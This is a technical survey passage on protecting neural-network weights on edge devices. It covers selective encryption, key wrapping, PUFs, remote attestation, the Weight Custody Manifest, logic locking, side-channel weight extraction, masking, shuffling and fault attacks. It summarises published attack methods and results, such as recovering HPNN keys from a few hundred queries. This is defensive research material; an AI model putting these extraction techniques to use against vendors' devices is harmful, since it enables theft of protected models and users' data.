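Integrity checks for language models are also getting faster. *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) hides the checks inside the weights by adjusting their least significant bits during compression. For a model with half a billion weights, reading the weights took 1.95% longer with separate tags and 0.41% longer with SILK. The adjustments made the models worse at predicting text by less than 0.4% on average on the standard measure. SILK protects only integrity, so a chip would still need encryption, and the results come from a circuit design that nobody has manufactured.

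Encryption adds much more running time when the memory chips do the arithmetic (processing in memory). The arithmetic has to run on plaintext, so the chip can't overlap decryption with a fetch. *YAVIN* (2026) reports that encryption added 34.2% to the running time of edge workloads with 8-bit numbers, and 9.3% with 32-bit numbers. Among larger language models, the 8-bit figure ranged from 14% to 557%, because the fixed overhead is a larger share of the running time in models that do less matrix arithmetic.

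### Encrypting only the important weights

If decryption is the bottleneck, a designer can encrypt only part of the data. SEAL ranks the rows of weights in each layer by the sum of their absolute values and encrypts the half with the largest sums. Small weights usually affect a network's answers less, and engineers often delete them to shrink a model. SEAL also encrypts the activations that the encrypted rows multiply, because someone who can see both the input and the output of a layer may be able to solve for its weights. It fully encrypts the first two convolutional layers, the last convolutional layer and the last fully connected layer.

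If only some of the weights are encrypted, an attacker could keep the exposed ones and train replacements for the rest. Zuo and colleagues tested this attack on three classifiers of small images. The attacker had 5,000 images and used the device's answers to label 40,000 more. A copy of the complete model was about 94% accurate. With all the weights encrypted, the attacker's best surrogate reached 75%. With 20% encrypted, it reached 80%, and with 40% or more encrypted, the exposed weights gave almost no advantage. The results for adversarial examples were similar, with no clear benefit to the attacker once half of the weights were encrypted.

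That result doesn't carry over to every model. *TT-SEAL* (Min, Jeon et al., 2026) applied SEAL's rule to a ResNet-18 compressed by tensor-train decomposition, which replaces a large block of weights with a chain of much smaller blocks. Even with more than 90% of the weights encrypted, the attacker's surrogate was better than under full encryption. Compression removes redundancy, so each remaining weight gives the attacker more information.

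TT-SEAL instead measures how much changing each small block affects the model's answers and errors. It then searches for the set of blocks that takes the least work to encrypt while keeping the attacker's surrogate at most three percentage points more accurate than it would be under full encryption. This meant encrypting 4.9% of the weights in ResNet-18, 6.5% in VGG-16 and 15.9% in MobileNetV2. It also protected the models about as well as full encryption against seven other ways of generating adversarial examples.

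Min and colleagues ran their models on an FPGA prototype of an edge processor. Decryption's share of ResNet-18's running time fell from 58% to 2.8%, making the whole run about 2.3 times as fast. But 58% is far above GuardNN's 3%. The prototype's list of main hardware blocks includes no AES engine, so the processor may have decrypted the weights in software. On a chip with a fast AES engine, there would be much less time to save.

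The deeper problem is that partial encryption has only been shown to resist the attacks its designers tried, by attackers with a particular amount of data, on small image-classification tasks. AES, by contrast, has withstood decades of attempts by cryptographers. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) tested an attacker who had up to 50,000 labelled images and had recovered some layers of a ResNet-18 through power measurements, but couldn't get the rest. Keeping those layers and retraining the others was an easier way to produce an equivalent model than training from scratch, and adversarial examples transferred better as the attacker recovered more layers.

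This doesn't directly refute SEAL, which exposes the least important rows of many layers rather than whole layers, but it shows that part of a model can be useful on its own. *PrivDNN* (2026) reports a similar result for a scheme in which users receive a partly encrypted model and run it without decrypting the secret units. The model was broken without the encrypted units, but tuning on 1,000 samples could improve it, and the paper acknowledges that stronger recovery attacks may follow. Designs that hide a small part of the weights in a TEE face the same objection.

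Selective encryption makes most sense where full encryption is slow, such as on a device that must decrypt in software. GuardNN's prototype, which had an adequate AES engine, encrypted everything with a slowdown of 3% or less. SEAL left half of most layers exposed and still slowed its simulated graphics card by 5% to 7%. The platforms are too different for a direct comparison, but exposing weights on hardware like GuardNN's would gain very little speed.

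## How are keys and models tied to one device?

Hardware decryption doesn't protect a model if the attacker has the key. STMicroelectronics leaves it to the developer to decide where the trusted application gets the key that it loads into the company's accelerator. The key has to be stored somewhere that keeps its contents when the device is switched off and that a person holding the device can't easily read. A vendor usually also wants each device to have a different key, so that an encrypted model copied from one camera won't run on another.

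### Where a key can live

One option is to store the key in fuses, tiny switches in the chip that the manufacturer can set once and nobody can reset. The manufacturer can wire them directly to the decryption circuit, so that software can use the key but never read it, even if an attacker has taken over the operating system. However, the key stays in the chip permanently, even with the power off, and a laboratory that opens the chip may be able to read it from the physical state of the fuses.

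A secure element is a small tamper-resistant chip or block that stores keys and uses them without releasing them. The rest of the device sends it encrypted data and gets back the decrypted result. It is designed to withstand probing, so it generally protects keys better than fuses in an ordinary processor do, but it is slow. At 100 KB per second, for example, decrypting the 25 MB of weights in ResNet-50 would take more than four minutes, and the accelerator needs all of them again for every image.

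The solution is to use two keys. The vendor encrypts the weights W with a model key K_m, and then encrypts the model key with the key K_i inside the secure element of device i:

E = Enc(K_m, W), and T_i = Enc(K_i, K_m).

Every device has the same large file E but a different short "wrapped" key T_i. When a device starts, its secure element recovers K_m from T_i and passes it to the accelerator's decryption circuit, which decrypts the weights at full speed. For a 16-byte model key, the secure element's work takes less than a fifth of a millisecond.

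The model key K_m then sits in the main chip for as long as the model runs, so the secure element no longer protects it. If the secure element is a separate chip, K_m also crosses the circuit board, so the two chips need an encrypted connection. The arrangement still keeps K_i safe. An attacker who captures K_m can decrypt this version of the model, but the vendor can encrypt the next version with a new model key, which the attacker would also have to capture.

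A TEE can also hold the key. *Using PSA Security Toolbox to protect ML on the edge* (Vakulenko, 2020) explains that Arm's Platform Security Architecture, a set of recommendations for chip designers, keeps model decryption keys in an isolated secure environment so that ordinary applications never handle them. Because a TEE runs software, it can check conditions before using a key, such as whether the model has the vendor's signature. But it shares a processor and power supply with the rest of the chip, and it resists physical attack less well than a secure element. It also needs somewhere to store its secrets when the power is off, so it usually relies on a root key in fuses or in one of the other places described here.

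Tying keys and models to one device doesn't help if the chip's debug port is open. Vakulenko points out that a debug interface can give full access to memory at any moment, which would include a decrypted model. Arm recommends that chips allow debugging only in a special mode that authorised parties can activate.

### Keys that come from manufacturing variation

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, derives a key from small manufacturing differences between chips of the same design, so there is no stored key for a laboratory to find when the power is off. In one common type, the chip reads some of its memory cells just after power-up, before any software has written to them. Tiny differences between transistors push each cell towards 0 or 1, and the resulting pattern is different on every chip but nearly the same each time on one chip. A circuit corrects the few bits that change and turns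 the pattern into a key.

The name "physical unclonable function" (PUF) overstates the protection. Vicente (2025), in *Modular Federated Learning*, writes that a PUF key rules out any possibility of cloning or extraction. Plaga and Merli (2015), in *A new Definition and Classification of Physical Unclonable Functions*, more carefully call a PUF a storage system with a mechanism "meant to impede" duplication, which should still work against an attacker who has had temporary access to the whole device. That is a design goal, and researchers have published attacks on devices that aim for it. *Linear and non-linear machine learning attacks on physical unclonable functions* (2023) cites a 2013 conference paper on cloning PUFs and a 2015 paper on attacking them with laser faults. Machine-learning attacks mainly threaten PUFs that answer many different challenges where an attacker can see the answers.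 If a PUF only produces a key for use inside the chip, its output stays hidden and physical attacks are the greater concern.

PUFs are also noisy, and a noisy key can cause problems for a neural network. *Device-Bind Key-Storageless Hardware AI Model IP Protection* (2022) proposes a PUF-based scheme that needs no stored key. It describes an earlier design for image networks that sometimes had to adjust the model's weights to get stable responses from the PUF, which affected the model's accuracy. Correcting the PUF's errors before using the key avoids this but requires some extra circuitry.

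### Getting the model key onto the device

Even when a device has a unique key from a fuse or PUF, the vendor still has to deliver the key that decrypts the model. Vakulenko notes that anyone who sees the model key at the factory can decrypt the model, and that strict control over secret keys there is complicated and expensive. One remedy is special equipment that physically protects the keys on the production line. The other is to put an initial set of keys into each chip while it is being made, or at a trusted distribution centre. The vendor can then send the model key encrypted, either during assembly at an untrusted factory or after the customer has connected the device to the internet.

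Waiting until the device is in use lets the vendor check its state first. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, describe the general method in a 2023 document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. The document, also known as RFC 9334, gives protecting a machine-learning model from a device's own buyer as one of its use cases. For a camera, the process could go like this:

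1. The camera starts. Code in read-only memory computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the next program before running it. That program does the same for the one after it, up to the protected software that will handle the model.
2. The camera asks the manufacturer for the model key. The manufacturer's server replies with a random number that it will accept only once.
3. A protected part of the camera signs the hashes, the random number and a temporary public key. In the RATS vocabulary, the camera is the Attester and this signed bundle is its Evidence.
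4. A Verifier checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware, using information from the chipmaker, and compares the hashes with those of approved software. It sends its result to the server, which is the Relying Party.
5. If the server accepts the result, it encrypts the model key with the temporary public key and sends it to the camera. Only the protected part of the camera can decrypt it.

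The architecture defines the roles but not the exact protocol, so the random number and the temporary key are one way to implement it. The random number stops someone from reusing old evidence from an uncompromised camera. The temporary key stops someone on the network or in the camera's operating system from reading the model key in transit. The server can also send the model itself instead of a key. Qualcomm's accelerator card, described earlier, uses a similar exchange with a new public key for each session.

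Attestation shows which software started, but that software can still have bugs. Oesch and colleagues call even a trustworthy measurement a snapshot, because finding the correct model in storage doesn't prove that the device later used it for a particular answer. They add that a hash reported by an untrusted application proves little, so the component that takes the measurement also needs protection.

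On a device with an accelerator, the weights may end up on a different processor from the one that was attested. Birkholz and colleagues cover devices made of several parts, such as a network router with many slots. Each part produces its own evidence, and a lead part collects it and passes it to the Verifier. An edge device with a separate accelerator needs something similar because, as Oesch and colleagues note, measuring only the main processor gives no information about the accelerator.

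### Release as a lease

The same problem arises when a company runs a supplier's model on its own machines. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (4 September 2026) recommends that the supplier and customer get evidence about the machine before they release weights, keys or data to it. It also warns that unless the whole route is protected, a privileged host or an unprotected path to the accelerator may expose decrypted weights. Both parties then also have to trust the accelerator's driver.

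Microsoft treats trust in the machine and trust in the model file separately. Attestation covers the machine, while provenance, a verifiable record of where a file came from and how it was built, covers the model. An attested machine will still run a model that someone tampered with before delivery, and an attacker who compromises a machine can steal the weights of an authentic model. Customers who depend on the model's answers therefore need provenance, though a vendor worried only about theft could do without it.

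Because a machine can change after it passes the check, Microsoft suggests treating each release as a renewable lease, which expires unless the machine periodically presents fresh evidence that it is still in the approved state. This suits servers with a permanent connection better than cameras. A 30-day lease lets a camera work for a month without a network, but it also gives a thief who takes the camera offline up to 30 days. A one-hour lease leaves the thief little time, but it stops the camera when the network is down for more than an hour. Microsoft advises that devices without a connection enforce their rules locally and postpone risky operations that their hardware can't protect. Postponing may not be possible for a heart monitor, since Oesch and colleagues warn that interrupting one can do as much harm as an attack.

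A lease also depends on the device deleting the key when the lease expires. An approved program will do this, but an attacker who has already copied the weights has no reason to.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads in hardware-isolated environments, published an open standard for this kind of release, the Weight Custody Manifest. According to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), it lets a model's builder set conditions under which others can decrypt the model's weights, and withdraw access if the conditions change. OPAQUE published a preliminary specification, a software kit and 91 public tests.

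Imran Siddique, a senior executive at OPAQUE, summed up the manifest's purpose as "WCM protects the model from the customer." In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, he gives the example of a company that wants to run an AI agent on its own machines to answer questions about sensitive internal records, while the model's supplier wants only an approved program to be able to use the weights. The manifest is supposed to satisfy both by letting the customer run the machine while a policy that everyone can check controls access to the weights.

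Much as in the camera example, a protected workload asks a key broker for a single-use challenge. The main processor, and the graphics processor if the policy requires it, produce evidence that ties together the challenge, a measurement of the running software and a temporary key. The broker checks the signatures, the certificates and their revocation status, and whether the evidence is fresh. It then either encrypts the model key for that workload alone or refuses the request.

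OPAQUE reports that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre graphics processor, and on separate AMD and Intel servers in commercial clouds. The public demonstration shows much less, because it runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic checks for graphics processors, so passing them shows that the protocol's logic works as written, but not that a particular machine protects a key. None of the hardware OPAQUE lists is a camera, phone or microcontroller, and a small device may have no equivalent way to produce evidence about its accelerator.

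Pogorelec also notes that attestation in general cannot show whether a valid signature came from the approved chip or from an attacker who has extracted the chip's signing key. With that key, an ordinary computer could pose as an approved device and receive the model. Attestation therefore relies on the same kind of key storage as the encryption, and storing the signing key insecurely undermines both.

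### Ten thousand devices, one model

Suppose a vendor sells 10,000 cameras that all run the same 25 MB model. Encrypting the model separately for each camera would mean preparing 250 GB of files. With wrapped keys, the vendor encrypts the model once and prepares a 16-byte wrapped key for each camera, 160 KB in all. Either way, a camera can't decrypt a model copied from another camera's flash chip, whereas it could if the whole product line shared one key.

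*RBNN* (2021) applies the same idea to a network that can do several tasks, so that customers pay for each task separately. Each task has its own key, which is the same on every device. The vendor combines it with a device's PUF key to make a user key that unlocks only that task on that device. In a toy version that uses XOR, suppose the task key is 0xB4 and the first device's PUF key is 0x3D. The first customer's user key is then 0xB4 ⊕ 0x3D = 0x89. On a second device, whose PUF key is 0xE1, that user key gives 0x89 ⊕ 0xE1 = 0x68, which unlocks nothing. The second customer needs 0xB4 ⊕ 0xE1 = 0x55. A real design would need a stronger way of combining the keys, because with XOR anyone who learns the task key can work out their own device's PUF key.

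Device-unique keys offer much less protection once an attacker extracts plaintext weights from one camera. The attacker then has the whole model and doesn't need the other 9,999 keys, because they all protect the same weights. Vakulenko made this argument for Arm in 2020, writing that physical attacks are too expensive to repeat on many devices, but that a model or decryption key from one device can support a software attack on hundreds or even millions of others.

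The attacker can also tolerate failed attempts. If each extraction attempt independently has a 90% chance of ruining the camera, someone who buys ten cameras still has a 65% chance of getting the weights at least once. The security of the fleet is therefore closer to that of its weakest unit than to the average.

Separate keys still limit the damage because the vendor can refuse future model keys to a camera it knows is compromised without cutting off the rest. It couldn't do this if all the cameras shared one key. Oesch and colleagues recommend that each device have its own credentials and limited authority, and that no device be able to sign updates for the others. But they add that revocation can't recall weights someone has already extracted. To make one stolen copy less valuable, a vendor would have to vary the model itself between devices. The comparison with software protections considers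 how much that helps.

### Networks that need a key to work

A vendor can also build the key into the network itself, rather than encrypt an ordinary network, so that the weights are useless without the key even in plaintext. Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020) proposed the best-known version, Hardware Protected Neural Network (HPNN), in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*. The vendor can publish the weights, and only customers with a chip that holds the key can use them properly.

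HPNN picks some of the network's units and gives each one a secret bit K. Before the unit applies ReLU, the hardware multiplies its sum by (−1)^K:

z = (−1)^K (a · x + b),

where x is the unit's input, a its weights and b a constant. Suppose the sum is 2.5. If K is 0, the unit passes on 2.5. If K is 1, the sum becomes −2.5 and ReLU turns it into 0. The vendor fixes the key before training, and the training adjusts all the weights to suit it. A thief who runs the weights on ordinary hardware, which flips nothing, gets the wrong value from about half of the protected units whenever the sum isn't zero. Chakraborty and colleagues measured drops in accuracy of 73% to 80% for unauthorised use, depending on the network and dataset. They also found that HPNN resisted a type of attack that retrains the stolen network.

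This adds little overhead, since the chip only flips some signs and never decrypts a stream of weights. But it is secure only if nobody can work out the key by comparing the published weights with a working device's outputs, an assumption that AES doesn't need.

Li, Zhao and colleagues showed in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) that this assumption fails. Their attacker had the network's structure and published weights, and could send inputs to a working device and see its output scores. The attacker had no training data and couldn't read the key from the hardware, but still recovered every bit of it in all twelve combinations of network and key length they tested. The table shows the longest key for each network.

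| Network | Key length | Accuracy with the right key | Accuracy with random wrong keys | Queries to recover the key | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network | 128 bits | 98.1% | 7.5% | 444 | 0.35 seconds |
| LeNet | 128 bits | 99.0% | 16.4% | 1,464 | 10 seconds |
| ResNet-18 | 196 bits | 95.2% | 94.9% | 122,744 | 21 minutes |
| Vision transformer | 196 bits | 98.9% | 98.0% | 95,808 | 1 hour 52 minutes |

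Finding the key here took only 444 queries, whereas guessing a 128-bit AES key would take far too many attempts to be practical. A long key didn't help much because the effects of its bits could be detected separately in the network's answers.

The fourth column shows a problem almost as serious as the attack. On the two larger networks, random wrong keys hardly lowered the accuracy, so a thief could have ignored the lock and still had a good model. This is hard to reconcile with the large drops that Chakraborty and colleagues reported. The most likely explanation is that a random wrong key gets only about half of the 196 locked units wrong, too few to matter in a network of that size. If so, a vendor would have to lock many more units. That would also slow the attack, since Li and colleagues found that longer keys took more queries to recover, but nothing in their results suggests that it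 would prevent the attack.

Limiting the query rate would help only a little. A device that processes 30 images per second would answer all 122,744 queries for ResNet-18 in a little over an hour, and even at one per second they would take about a day and a half. A device that reveals only its final decision, not the scores, should be harder to attack, but the experiments don't show how much harder. Li and colleagues conclude that HPNN and every variant they could foresee are insecure, though their experiments covered only sign flips and their conclusion about the variants rests on analysis. They suggest building the key into the accelerator's arithmetic units instead, so that each key bit affects more of the computation, and leave this to future work.

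Goldstein, Patil and colleagues (2021), in *Preventing DNN Model IP Theft via Hardware Obfuscation*, had already criticised HPNN because a vendor that wants a different key for each customer has to retrain the network for each one. Their scheme takes a trained network and swaps some of its filters, the blocks of weights in a convolutional layer, according to a secret key, so each customer can get a different key without retraining. The part of the accelerator that loads the weights undoes the swaps.

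The lock's strength varied a lot between networks. Swapping filters with a 32-bit key lowered accuracy by about 62% on ResNet-50 but only 17% on ResNet-18. Swapping single rows or columns had almost no effect with keys of up to 64 bits. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that vendors could choose a small drop to keep a thief from noticing the lock, but the thief might be satisfied with a slightly worse model. They tested the scheme against brute force and a genetic search. Li and colleagues argue that this kind of obfuscation is vulnerable to removal because the training never tied the key to the weights. Besides the swaps, Goldstein and colleagues' full design encrypts the weights in memory and delivers models through a hardware root of trust.

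A PUF can supply the key for a partly encrypted network. *Hardware-Dependent Encryption for AI Models* (2024), from the Austrian research centre SCCH, describes a prototype that protects models controlling production machines. The software encrypts the weights of the most influential units with a key from the machine's hardware and decrypts them while the model runs. On a cloned machine, the key is wrong and the accuracy falls sharply. The scheme works with any trained model and needs no special chip. SCCH names retraining the partly encrypted model as a major threat, which matches the evidence on selective encryption in the previous section.

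Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) shrink the secret further in *Edge Deep Learning Model Protection via Neuron Authorization*. Their method, EdgePro, trains a network to answer correctly only when a few randomly chosen units have fixed secret values. During half of the training, those units run normally and the network learns wrong answers. The device then has to encrypt only the list of units and their values, which a secure element could easily handle. The protected networks lost about 1% of their accuracy. But EdgePro assumes an attacker who can read the device's memory at any time, and the secret values must be decrypted whenever the model runs. Unless protected hardware sets them, such an attacker could read them from memory.

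Some designs instead restrict which models a device will run. Chen, Fu and colleagues developed DeepAttest, in which a TEE lets a model run only if it carries a fingerprint specific to the device. This gives a hardware maker control over which models its customers run on its products. DeepAttest doesn't keep the weights secret, and a thief can avoid the check by running a copied model on other hardware.

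## What still leaks when the hardware encrypts the weights?

Even if an accelerator decrypts its weights inside the chip and nobody outside the vendor ever gets the key, someone who holds the device can still measure the chip while it calculates, watch which memory addresses it reads, disturb it until it makes mistakes, or train a copy on its answers. Encrypting the weights does little against most of these attacks. It is hard to tell from the literature exactly how little, because most published attacks targeted devices with unencrypted weights, and encryption might have changed the results.

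### Measuring the chip while it calculates

The numbers a chip multiplies affect its power use and electromagnetic emissions because switching more bits takes more energy. For example, multiplying an input of 3 by a weight of 42 gives 126, or 0111 1110 in binary, which has six ones. A weight of 43 would give 129, or 1000 0001, which has two. A single recording is too noisy to show the difference, but over thousands or millions of recordings with known inputs, the correct weight predicts the signal better than the other candidates. Cryptographers have used this correlation analysis to recover encryption keys since 2004. Encrypting the memory doesn't prevent it, because the multiplier works on plaintext.

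*SoK: Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024) reviews the published attacks of this kind. In these attacks, the attacker is close to a device without countermeasures, can record its power use or emissions, and owns an identical device to practise on. To recover weights, the attacker must also know the model's structure and its inputs. These conditions are plausible for a camera sold in shops.

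The best-known tests on commercial edge hardware cover three product lines. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, recorded the emissions of two NVIDIA Jetson boards as the boards ran an image classifier. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *TPUXtract*, did the same with Google's Edge TPU, the accelerator on its Coral boards. Gongye and colleagues attacked the DPU, an accelerator that AMD-Xilinx supplies as a circuit design for FPGAs.

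| Device | Effort | What the attacker recovered | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Nano, 16-bit weights | 10 days of recording, plus one or two to align the recordings | 9,564 parameters from the first two layers | Not in the threat model |
| Jetson Orin Nano, 8-bit weights | One day of recording and one of alignment | 316 weights from the first layer | Not in the threat model |
| Google Edge TPU | About three hours per layer | The structure of 18 vision models, 99.91% correct on average, but no weights | Not in the threat model |
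| AMD-Xilinx DPU | Recordings of emissions | The structure, and the weights of the first two layers | The accelerator's design, not the weights |

In the last row, the encryption covers the source files of the circuit, which AMD-Xilinx wants to keep from competitors, not the weights. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) describes the DPU as an encrypted accelerator in this sense. *Evil from Within* (2023), a study of backdoors hidden in accelerators, found that an attacker can still recover the design, alter it and encrypt it again.

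None of these tests shows an attack on encrypted weights. The attacks on the Jetson boards and the DPU would probably still have worked with encryption, because they picked up signals from the arithmetic, which happens after decryption. The Edge TPU attack relied on the distinctive signal of each type of layer, which encryption wouldn't remove. On a Jetson without encryption, an attacker with administrator rights can read the weights straight from shared memory, as Naskar did, which is much easier than measuring physical signals. Physical measurement becomes important once encryption stops attackers from reading the weights this way.

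### How much of a model this yields

Few of these attacks have come close to recovering a whole model. Horvath and colleagues needed five or six minutes of computation per weight, so a million weights would take about ten years on one machine, although the work could easily be split across many. They thought a full extraction was beyond their own resources but within those of a well-funded company or state. Their target also had random weights instead of trained ones. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access, but that advice gives vendors little protection when the attacker is the customer.

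*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* simulated an attacker with perfect, noise-free measurements to test how hard it would be to copy a whole network. Copying an eight-layer network well enough to match its accuracy took 5,000 recordings, and the 11-layer VGG-11 took 20,000. For ResNet-18, 200,000 were not enough. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million. As of November 2026, the paper's researchers knew of no attack that had extracted every layer of a trained, realistic model from an edge device. *Guess My Weight*, published a month earlier, still concerns recovering a single 32-bit weight.

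Rounding is part of the reason. In 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, the representable numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.0078 apart. If a running sum is 8, adding 0.002 or 0.003 leaves it at 8, so the attacker can't tell which one the chip added. The data also varies less in deeper layers, so candidates are harder to tell apart. Integer accelerators, such as STMicroelectronics' Neural-ART, don't have the floating-point problem, so the simulation may overstate the difficulty on them. But integer hardware can be hard to attack for another reason. Beyond the first layer of the Orin Nano's network, each intermediate result combines four weights, which leaves about four billion combinations to check.

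An attacker may not need exact weights, though the studies seem to disagree. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues added random errors to trained networks and found that MobileNet, a small image classifier, needed weights that correlated at least 99.94% with the originals to stay above 78% accuracy on a simple task. The best extraction they knew of reached 99.75%. But in the 2026 simulation, approximate copies often worked about as well as the original and took far fewer recordings than exact ones. The results probably differ because a real extraction tends to confuse weights that produce almost the same sums, which reduces accuracy less than random errors do.

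The same simulation recovered a complete AES key from fewer than ten noise-free recordings. A 16-byte key that decrypts every weight could therefore be a much easier target than the weights themselves, and a decryption circuit without side-channel protection might be the weakest part of the chip. Tessera's threat model excludes this kind of attack.

Weight encryption also leaves the user's data exposed. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues ran a classifier of handwritten digits on a Xilinx ZCU104 board and used the board's emissions to identify the digit being read 88.6% of the time, without knowing the model's weights or structure. Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, in *Leaking at the Edge*, report an attack that recovers inputs from the Coral Edge TPU, and *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) extends the threat to the prompts and output of language models. The attacker does not always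 have to open the case. *Kraken* (2026) reports measurable leakage from a desktop graphics card at a distance, though measuring leakage is far from recovering a model.

### Masking and shuffling

Masking splits each secret number into random parts so that no single measurement depends on the secret. To hide a weight of 47 in eight-bit arithmetic, a chip might generate the random number 200 and compute with 200 and 103, which add up to 303, or 47 after subtracting 256. It multiplies each part by the input separately and combines the results later, using a new random number each time. This works well for multiplication and addition, but ReLU's output depends on whether the complete sum is negative, so the chip needs special circuits to determine the sign without combining the parts.

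Masking adds a lot of overhead. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of the first masked accelerators took twice as long and needed 2.7 times as many of the FPGA's basic logic blocks. Extending the protection to a whole network made it 3.5 times as slow and 5.9 times as large. Oesch and colleagues cite a later family of designs with an area-delay overhead, which is the growth in chip area multiplied by the growth in running time, of 4.7 to 5.4 times. A factor of 5 could mean a circuit 2.5 times as large that takes twice as long. The better memory encryption designs add only a few percent of overhead. Masking also doesn't guarantee security, since researchers later broke a masked implementation through power leakage caused by heat.

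Masking only the decryption circuit, which is small, would add much less overhead. It would protect the key but leave the multipliers exposed, so an attacker could still recover the weights, but only one by one and with all the difficulties described above. This may be a sensible compromise for a mass-market camera, though no study here tests it.

Shuffling adds less overhead. The chip does a layer's multiplications in a random order, which doesn't change the sum but hides which part of a recording belongs to which weight. Brosch and colleagues estimated that this would raise the number of recordings needed to attack even a tiny three-layer network to about 47 million. But the software has to choose the random order, and the usual method includes a division whose power use reveals its result. Ganesan and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker could use this to put the recordings back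 in their original order.

Ganesan and colleagues proposed doing the shuffling in a separate circuit, which doesn't help chips already on sale. Puškáč and colleagues instead rewrote the software to avoid the division that leaks information. Their version took 4% longer than the leaky one for a layer of 100 units and 0.49% longer for a layer of 1,000. It needs extra memory for two lists, each as long as the largest layer. They tested it with a small network on a Cortex-M4, a common microcontroller, and their attack no longer recovered the weights.

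Shuffling the order of multiplications suits processors that multiply one pair of numbers at a time. An accelerator does hundreds or thousands of multiplications at once, so there is much less order to shuffle. For the Edge TPU, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *No TPU Left Behind*, instead train several versions of each layer, any of which works with any version of the next. The device picks a version of each layer at random for every run. Accuracy changed by less than 1%. Running time and model size grow in proportion to the number of versions, because for convolutional layers the TPU has to compute every version and discard all but the one picked.

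If each of L layers has V versions, an attacker who works through the network one layer at a time faces only V versions of each. The number of possible networks, V to the power L (1,024 for two versions and ten layers), therefore overstates the protection. Kurian and colleagues' better evidence is a standard statistical test for leakage, which fell below the usual detection threshold for most of the network but not all of it. Passing the test means that no obvious leak appeared in the number of recordings tested. An attack designed for this defence could still succeed, as has often happened with other defences in this field. *Double Strike* (2026) reports breaking countermeasures based on approximation, which hide the weights by skipping some of the arithmetic.

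### What memory traffic gives away

Counter mode and ST's cipher encrypt the contents of memory but not the addresses, so someone who taps the connection to memory can still see how much data the chip reads, from where and when. The first layer of ResNet-50 has 64 filters of 7 × 7 × 3 weights, or 9,408 bytes at one byte each. An observer who sees the accelerator read a block of about this size before writing its first results has a good idea of the layer's shape.

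Hua, Zhang and Suh demonstrated the problem in 2018 on an FPGA accelerator, two years before the GuardNN design. They recovered the network's layout and the sizes of its main layers from memory accesses and their timing. According to the 2024 paper *TEESlice*, they also learned part of the weights because the accelerator skipped zeros. Kurian and colleagues list activation functions and pooling layers among the details the attack missed. Encrypting the memory contents would not have stopped the attack, because it relied on access patterns.

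Without encryption, an eavesdropper in the same position can learn far more. Nayan and colleagues list an attack called Hermes that reconstructed a complete model from traffic on the link between a computer and its graphics card. They contrast it with DeepSniffer, which inferred only the model's structure from memory traffic, and whose results they reproduced. Encrypting the traffic can therefore limit an eavesdropper to the model's structure, though that still helps an attacker choose a public model to imitate or to build adversarial examples on.

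Access patterns can also reveal weights on an ordinary processor, even inside a TEE. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) tested a small model in an SGX enclave, a protected region whose memory Intel's processor encrypts. The attacker could see which pages of memory the enclave used, which usually requires control of the operating system. Common implementations of activation functions use memory differently depending on the value they process, which let the attacker recover the weights and biases. The leak came from the software, so a library that accesses memory the same way for every value would remove it.

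Attacks published by three academic teams in 2025 exposed a different weakness. The servers they targeted encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext every time, without the changing version numbers described earlier, so an observer can tell when a value repeats. Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail used a small circuit board between a server's processor and its memory modules to defeat Intel and AMD TEEs. WireTap and TEE.fail also extracted the keys that Intel machines use to sign attestation evidence, with equipment costing about $1,000 or less.

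The attacks don't carry over directly to most edge devices. Phones and cameras usually have their memory soldered or stacked on the processor, so there is no socket for such a board. Repeated ciphertext also reveals little about weights, because they never change. Activations do change, so a design that encrypts them without version numbers would have the same weakness. The more immediate risk to a model's owner is theft of the signing keys that attestation depends on.

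### Pushing the hardware into errors

Two attacks used software to induce faults through a processor's power-management controls and steal keys from a TEE, without physical access to the device. In CLKSCREW (2017), Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo recovered cryptographic keys from TrustZone on an Arm-based phone. In Plundervolt (2020), Murdock and colleagues recovered keys from SGX enclaves on Intel processors. Neither attack involved a neural network, but a TEE can't keep an encrypted model secret if an attacker can extract its keys. Oesch and colleagues treat both as results about specific implementations, which don't show that every TrustZone or SGX chip is vulnerable.

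An FPGA loads its circuit from a configuration file each time it starts, and manufacturers encrypt the file to keep the circuit secret and prevent tampering. In the Starbleed attack, Ender, Moradi and Paar (2020) defeated both protections on Xilinx's 7-Series and Virtex-6 chips using only the interface that loads the file. They called the silicon "unpatchable" because the flaw is in the hardware. The attack doesn't necessarily work on other FPGA families. Even when the file's encryption holds, it protects only the circuit, so weights that the FPGA loads separately from external memory need their own encryption.

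Some fault attacks target the model's memory. In a rowhammer attack, software reads one row of a memory chip so often that it disturbs bits in neighbouring rows. *DeepSteal* (2021) used this effect to learn enough of a model's weights to build a working copy, and Nayan and colleagues reproduced the result. Weight encryption should blunt this attack, because the bits in main memory would be ciphertext. An integrity check would still be needed to stop an attacker from corrupting the weights. Faults can also disrupt the arithmetic. Luo and colleagues lowered a network's accuracy by disturbing an accelerator on a cloud FPGA.

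Some FPGAs can erase the keys when their sensors detect abnormal voltage or temperature. Oesch and colleagues warn that an attacker who can trigger this erasure on purpose may be able to shut down a satellite at a critical moment. A vendor therefore has to decide whether it is worse to lose the model or the device.

### Copying the answers

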